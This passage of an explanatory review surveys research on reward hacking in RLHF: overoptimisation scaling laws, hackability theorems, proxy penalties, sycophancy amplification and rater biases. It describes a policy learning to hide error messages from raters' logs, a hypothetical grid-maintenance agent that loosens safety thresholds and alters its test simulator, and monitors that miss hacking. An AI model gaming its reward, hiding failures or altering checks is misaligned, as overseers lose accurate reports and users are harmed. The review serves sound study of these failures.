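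Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score could rise further before falling. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculated that collecting new comparisons during training should reduce the extremal part but not the regressional part. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and had the same effect as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

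These results come from GPT-3-generation models. They are also limited because the "true" reward was the score of another reward model with the same kind of architecture. The experiment therefore measured how badly a small reward model imitates a larger one when the small model's score is maximised. It did not measure any gap between the labels and what people want, such as one caused by raters' biases.

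The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, so a model again stood in for people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their theory, as in the best-of-1,000 example, the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M answers and provides no information about the rest. The gain from choosing among those answers grows only as the square root of log M, even if every comparison is correct. A limit on KL divergence also caps the gain, at a level that grows as the square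 root of the divergence allowed. The lower of the two caps applies, so developers should increase the permitted divergence only roughly in line with log M, because going further adds risk without raising the achievable gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula, which uses the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this score. A straight line in M explained 57.1%. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact law. If the law is right, squaring the number of comparisons,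 say from 500 to 250,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The study did not use human raters or train a policy.

Newer training algorithms have not eliminated the problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares peak gold rewards on held-out prompts. PPO reached 1.20, and GRPO, a newer algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 1.27. A standard robust method, which prepares for the worst plausible reward, reached only 0.79, so in this case excessive caution did more harm than good. The paper's own method reached 1.43. It considers a range of plausible rewards and minimises the furthest the policy could fall short of the best policy for any one of them.

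Goodhart's law is easy to see when the proxy is plainly bad. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. During training, it climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero.

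The true reward stayed flat even though the model's behaviour changed a lot, because guessing and not answering both earn a true reward close to zero. Before training, the model answered 90% of 320 test questions and got 50% of them right, which was no better than chance. Afterwards it gave a properly formatted answer to only 10.9% and got 7.2% right.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that withholding an answer is an optimal response to a reward like this one if answering adds nothing to the score. However, they can't tell whether the model learned to withhold answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward for length kept rising beyond that limit. By the end of training, responses were reaching the limit, so many answers may have been cut off. The experiment used a single training run and a deliberately crude reward, so it provides little evidence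 about how often carefully designed rewards fail.

Sahoo and Shenk's results also show that monitoring can miss reward hacking. The training included a KL penalty, but at an early checkpoint accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% to 33% while the logged divergence was still below 0.01. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect answers that look lawyerly whether or not they are correct. The score depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so after training it was near its maximum for almost every answer and could no longer separate good answers from bad. They conclude that a measure meant to detect reward hacking has to be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

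## When a proxy is safe to maximise

Goodhart's law describes how maximising a proxy can go wrong, but it leaves open whether some imperfect proxies are safe to maximise without limit. Several theorems, all of which assume that a true reward exists, show that almost none are. They also show that a limited amount of optimisation can be safe if the developer knows roughly how far the proxy departs from the true reward.

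### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie doesn't count as an opposite order, so an unhackable proxy can score two policies equally even when one has a higher true reward.

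In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much to the owner.

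Even the proxy for two rooms becomes hackable once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin and clean only the attic if it lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Skalse and colleagues consider Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where a policy can give its actions any probabilities. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable in this setting only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward.

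The proof relies on expected reward being linear in visit counts, which are the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The counts are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy, and each reward function slopes upwards in one direction through the space of such points. If two functions slope in different directions, some small steps raise one and lower the other. When the policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely, the point can move a small step in any direction the environment allows, including these. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because the small steps are still available.

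With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist. If the slope of the true reward is gradually turned until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking, the function that ties them is such a proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward function that distinguishes the policies ranks them in order along the line or in reverse, so two such functions either rank the policies identically or are hackable.

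Language models choose their responses at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by any amount, so the finite case does not apply to them. The theorem's setting is therefore realistic enough, but its definition of hackability is very strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never find either one. A proxy can also count as hackable because a good policy happens to score badly on it. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so a dishwashing reward that ignores the climate does little harm in this respect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned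 rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and then validating the policies before deployment.

### Leaving out something that matters

A robot could clean the attic without making the kitchen dirtier, but improving one thing more often uses up resources that something else needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this kind of constraint in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources rule out having a lot of everything. The robot maximises an incomplete proxy, one that depends on only some of the attributes.

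One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute costs more than the last. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they use the sum of those two as the proxy. Suppose that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero:

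| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it always drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. The damage in the example is modest because that minimum is zero. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, true utility ends up below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, provided the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

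Diminishing returns are common, but the other assumptions are more demanding. They require the proxy to ignore the omitted attribute completely and the robot to keep the same proxy indefinitely. A reward model fitted to people's overall judgements might still respond slightly to well-being. In the example, revenue and engagement are the best use of resources until all four attributes reach 5, so designers who stopped or revised the proxy at that point would keep the whole gain. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can guarantee improvement if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. The robot could instead hold every omitted attribute constant, but it would then have to protect things nobody had told it about.

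### When to stop

A proxy can also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of visit counts to work out when the true reward starts to fall. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy's visit counts through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When they reach a face, they have to continue along it.

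In a simple example, a walker on a flat map tries to maximise a proxy. The proxy rises fastest due north, while the true reward rises fastest 30 degrees east of north. The walker heads north until a wall blocks the way, then follows the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

| Direction | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1.00 | 0.87 |
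| Along a wall, 50 degrees west of north | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Along a wall, 70 degrees west of north | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The true reward stops rising when the walker heads 60 degrees west of north, where the proxy gain per unit of distance is 0.5, the sine of 30 degrees. To use this as a rule for early stopping, the developer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value. No true reward within that angle can have started falling by then. On the steepest path, the proxy gain per unit of distance falls with each new face, so the stopping point is also the best one on the path for the worst-case true reward.

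Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Almost all the proxies must have been hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, so a hackable proxy often does no harm even when a policy maximises it. The rewards were random, though, so we can infer little from the percentage about proxies that people design. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as one candidate for the true reward would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising.

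The rule depends on knowing θ. If θ is larger than the developer assumed, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of data used to learn the reward.

### Why low test error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on test data. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and a reward model scores every answer exactly, except for one worthless answer, which it scores 2 instead of 0. If the starting language model gives this answer once in a million responses, the average squared error on its responses is 0.000004, and a test set of 10,000 of them has only about a 1% chance of including the answer. But a policy that maximises the score will give it every time.

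Training has made the answer a million times more likely, so the average squared error on the policy's own responses is 4. The test error was accurate for the starting model but is almost irrelevant to the trained one. Whether the proxy is safe to maximise depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the data give to the answers that the new policy favours. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives an upper limit on regret, the shortfall compared with training on the true reward. The limit depends on the reward's error and a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large even when the error is bounded, so the paper's method chooses which answers to label with the aim of keeping that factor small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, for a given error in the reward model, any algorithm will have at least a certain regret in some cases, and that this minimum depends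 on the starting model's coverage of good answers.

The same thing happens when the reward is exact but a system trains in a flawed simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event that a policy learns to bring about repeatedly. They train the simulator against a policy that looks for the largest gap between simulated and real performance. In control tasks, this reduced errors in the most important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They argue the approach also applies to reward hacking in RLHF.

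A proxy would be safe to maximise if there were a limit on its largest error, but a limit on its average error isn't enough. If every score is within 0.1 of the answer's true value, the top-scoring answer can be at most 0.2 worse than the best answer, because its own score can be 0.1 too high and the best answer's 0.1 too low. But confirming such a limit by testing would mean checking every answer a language model might give, which nobody can do.

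### Staying close to familiar behaviour

If a proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour, the developer can penalise unfamiliar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

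In one simulation, autonomous cars share a road with human drivers and earn reward for the average speed of traffic. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times, so the proxy is reasonable. But cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). When a new policy raises the proxy, the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain. Here χ² (chi-squared) is a divergence that compares how often each state and action occurs under the two policies. It is the average of the ratio (new frequency divided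 by old) under the new policy, minus 1. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible share gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

The formula suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a larger penalty for a weaker correlation. The χ² divergence increases with the ratio of frequencies, whereas the KL divergence used as a penalty in RLHF increases only with the ratio's logarithm. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gained 1.5 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.002. Its χ² divergence is about 47,000, so the new penalty would subtract about 217 points.

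The new penalty compares the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin had similar action probabilities to the base policy, but left patients with very different glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but differ for agents that take many steps.

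Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table shows median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
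| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time, and training with the χ² penalty always did better. But the table reports the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. For RLHF, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was small.

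The required correlation is much easier to achieve than unhackability, and a reward model that predicts well on ordinary responses will usually have it. However, the theorem does not guarantee that any improvement is available. It also does not cover behaviour that never occurs under the base policy, so it is little help when a system needs to do something radically new. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea by training a policy against a set of sufficiently correlated rewards, so that the policy does not rely on any one of them.

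### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is mainly about radically new strategies. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, so a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to convey about the true reward to make such an objective safe to give to an extremely capable agent.

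Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. A humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The second is a capable agent that uses full knowledge of the environment to maximise an uninformed reward function, which also contains no such information. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something people could not live in. Marklund and colleagues expect the second case to be far worse, because the agent is competent at the wrong task. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

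Mutual information measures how much the designer conveys, as the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer sends a message of fixed length and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must have at least that many bits. This holds whether the designer writes code or labels data.

A toy version of their model shows why the number can be enormous. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worth 0. Each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones will be. The agent finds out, and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Singling out one safe outcome takes about 10 bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000. But that outcome will almost certainly be unattainable, so the designer has to provide alternatives, about a billion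 of them. For the agent to end up with a safe outcome half the time, the bound is

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(½ ‖ 1/1,000) ≈ 1 billion × 3.98 bits

The KL term compares a coin that lands heads half the time with one that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses. The total is about 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. The general theorem has the same form but replaces ½ with the safety threshold and 1/1,000 with a quantity based on the results of maximising an uninformed reward.

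Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could rule out this trick once someone had noticed it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

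The strongest assumption behind the theorem is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because rewards aren't independent. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound then depends on the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance could be as small as before, because similar outcomes might be attainable or unattainable together.

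That argument is less convincing for broad groups. If "the grid runs much as it did last year" is a group of uniformly safe outcomes and the agent can achieve one of them half the time, the bound in the toy example falls from 4 billion bits to 8. The bound then no longer proves that the designer needs billions of bits, though 8 might not be enough. So the result depends heavily on whether a designer can describe broad kinds of outcome that are attainable and reliably safe. The bound also counts all the information in the proxy, including what a reward model takes from its underlying language model, although nobody knows how much of that would help to identify safe outcomes.

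Three other assumptions matter. The first is that knowing which outcomes are attainable tells you nothing about which are good. The second is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, which excludes later corrections and questions. The third is that the agent finds the exact maximum of the proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with frozen parameters, and that such systems do not explicitly maximise a reward after deployment. These systems may still behave as if they were maximising one.

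Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and some of these are better than others. Then some proxy and some strength of optimisation will beat all of those policies on average, however few bits the designer can convey. The proof uses a proxy made of a very faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise. Optimising this proxy slightly helps on average, much as the walker's first steps north raised both rewards. The theorem shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it, and the gain could be tiny.

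### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

A pessimist can point out that, in all these results, nothing guarantees that maximising a proxy without limit is safe unless the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Every positive guarantee restricts how far the policy can go and depends on a number that developers can only estimate, such as θ or r. The restrictions also lower performance. Companies want systems that discover strategies people have not thought of, but the guarantees do not cover those strategies. On this reading, current methods work because systems are not yet capable enough to find the worst flaws in their rewards, and each improvement in capability reduces the margin of safety.

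An optimist can reply that worst-case theorems are a poor guide to typical cases. Most of the random proxies tested by Karwowski and colleagues caused no fall in true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues improved on the base policy even with badly flawed proxies. Some errors are useful, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful or beneficial by their effect on training. Besides reward hacking, the harmful errors include giving a bad answer a middling score, which makes training stall around that answer. Developers also revise their rewards, which breaks an assumption of the most alarming theorems. A system could also treat its reward as uncertain instead of maximising it.

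An unlimited optimiser cannot safely maximise a fixed proxy, but no current system is an unlimited optimiser, and the theorems do not establish how close to one a system can safely come. Much depends on whether people can notice what has gone wrong and correct it before the system has moved much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, revising the proxy, works under that condition.

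## How human feedback departs from what people want

Revising a proxy helps only if the new feedback reveals what was wrong with the old proxy, which is unlikely if raters keep making the same mistakes.

### Noise and bias

Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a flattering one. They want the accurate answer, but the task is hard and each rater picks it only 60% of the time. A majority of 11 raters picks it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time. The raters' mistakes are noise, so with enough comparisons a reward model will rank the two answers correctly.

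Now suppose raters want the accurate answer just as much, but the flattering one is so pleasant to read that they pick it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1, gives the flattering answer an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.20 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000, so more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The developer can't detect the problem from the labels, because noisy raters who did want flattery would produce the same ones.

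Optimisation can increase the bias. If a model initially gives the flattering answer half the time, the best policy under a weak KL penalty (τ = 0.1) gives it 98% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what counts as a bias when there are many possible answers. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They consider every pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices and the data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

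Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be outrageous. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. Their average is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken view added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of n answers made sycophancy more common as n grew, while on the others it made sycophancy rarer.

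### What the rater cannot see

One source of bias is missing information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider raters who judge an agent's work from an incomplete log of what it did. They assume that each rater forms beliefs about what happened and chooses according to the expected reward under those beliefs.

In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The attempt succeeds half the time, adding 10 if it works and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps any error message out of the log, but a hidden failure is slightly worse for the user, subtracting 6 instead of 5.

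A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, they will value the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding a failure makes it look better by 2.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True expected reward | Expected reward as the rater judges it |
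|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF learns the right-hand column, so it selects the policy that hides errors. In this example, hiding errors stops being an advantage only if the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it looks better to the rater and increases the average amount by which the rater overestimates the reward. Here that average rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition concerns effects and requires no intention to deceive. The next section covers systems that do learn to mislead their raters.

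In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy makes the rater underestimate it less on average but earns a lower true reward. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that is optimal under RLHF but not under the true reward must show at least one of the two failures, relative to any truly optimal policy that is not optimal under RLHF.

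Another of their examples shows overjustification and how to correct it. An agent that has installed Python can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5, failure subtracts 1, and the two are equally likely. The default log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. A verbose log would show the success, but reading that output subtracts 1. The true expected gain is 2 with the default log and 1.5 with the verbose one. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that no output means success, the default installation seems to lose 0.25, and RLHF selects the verbose log.

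A learner that knows what the rater saw and believed can recover the true reward. The learner can infer the value of Python alone from other logs, and can tell from the rater's choices that a silent log is worth 0.5 more to them. Since the rater gave success a 10% chance, the learner divides 0.5 by 0.1 and finds that NumPy is worth 5. In experiments with a simulated rater, this learner chose the default installation whether the rater gave silent success a 10% or a 90% chance.

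The same correction failed in the CUDA example above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two values. The correction also needs the rater's beliefs as an input. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided the feedback is otherwise sufficient. But it would be very hard to describe what a real person believes after skimming a log with thousands of lines.

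### What the rater expects the system to do

A rater who sees everything that happened can still be wrong about what the system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, where a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who watches a clip of the car on the cliff road may prefer that road, assuming the car will keep driving well. If the trained car drives worse than the rater assumed, that preference teaches it to take the road where its mistakes are most dangerous.

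In their model, the probability that a rater makes a given choice depends on how good each action would be if the system then behaved as the rater expects. The best expectation for a rater to hold is what training can achieve with the comparisons available, which is not always perfect performance.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random for some share of its steps, and simulated raters assumed a share that might be wrong. The table shows the average return after training:

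| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when raters had correct beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. The exception, the agent with 10% random moves, did better when raters assumed it made none. The two agents with the most random moves did modestly worse under that assumption, because the trained policy walked close to the cliffs and often fell off.

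They also ran an experiment in which some participants first watched a self-driving car obey the rules and overtake safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

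People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The crash may also have made people more wary of fast driving in general, although their written comments suggest it lowered their opinion of this particular car.

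As a remedy, Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour before they choose. They warn that a developer could misuse this method by showing only flattering examples.

### When raters judge decisions

Raters can also give sensible answers that developers misread. Standard RLHF assumes that people comparing clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no collision, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

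Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips of behaviour by regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. If every step has a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards a goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. But the regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it. In human preferences collected in a simulated grid, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and a reward learned on this assumption led to better policies.

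In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that developers who fit the standard model to such preferences anyway learn the "optimal advantage" instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for anything worse. In the example, a step towards the goal gets 0 instead of −1, and a step away gets −2 instead of −1.

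This mistake is fairly harmless. An agent that maximises the exact advantage as if it were a reward still takes the best route, because the best action in every state earns 0 and all the others earn less. This may help explain why RLHF works well even though its assumption about people is wrong. However, if estimation errors put the best action above 0 in some states, a loop may have a positive total. The agent can then gain more by repeating the loop indefinitely than by finishing the task.

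The mistake also matters when the environment changes. If a road closes, a reward that subtracts 1 for each step still favours the best detour, while advantages from before the closure would favour the closed road.

Regret and total reward lead to the same choices for a chatbot that gives one reply to a prompt, but they can differ in longer conversations. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT have used scores learned from conversations to optimise each reply as if nothing came after it. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but reasonable if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later consequences.

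### Question design and rater fatigue

Some ratings have little to do with the answer. In the preference dataset PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that developers should treat RLHF as a survey. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on.

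When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of its prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart about 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

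Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies were not just random noise in PluriHarms, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers left open whether excluding these raters would produce a better reward model.

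Consistent ratings may still not measure what the developer had in mind. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. If each rater applies their own meaning consistently, repeating the questions won't expose the difference. The format of the question can also change the answer. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score on a numerical scale.

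A rater's condition might also affect their choices. Fatigue adds noise if it makes a rater click at random, but it adds bias if the rater starts to prefer shorter or more soothing answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress makes raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no direct evidence from preference raters and rely mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, who often work under similar arrangements.

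Their calculations show that a modest effect could matter. Suppose raters under strain give 20% of the labels, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. Labels that would have split evenly between two answers now split 53 to 47 in favor of the soothing one, which gives it an advantage of 0.12. With τ = 0.1, a policy that started with even odds would choose it about 77% of the time.

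Shared working conditions would make this bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and ratings within each group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation would not change the average bias, but would make estimates of that bias much less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences drift during a shift or after exposure to distressing material, which would require developers to record who rated what and when.

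### Momentary and considered wants

People can also want one thing in the moment and another on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a media platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement, such as how much they watch. Each user has an impulsive side that can keep them watching and a reflective side that judges whether the time was well spent. In this model, whether higher engagement benefits the user depends on which features of the content produced it.

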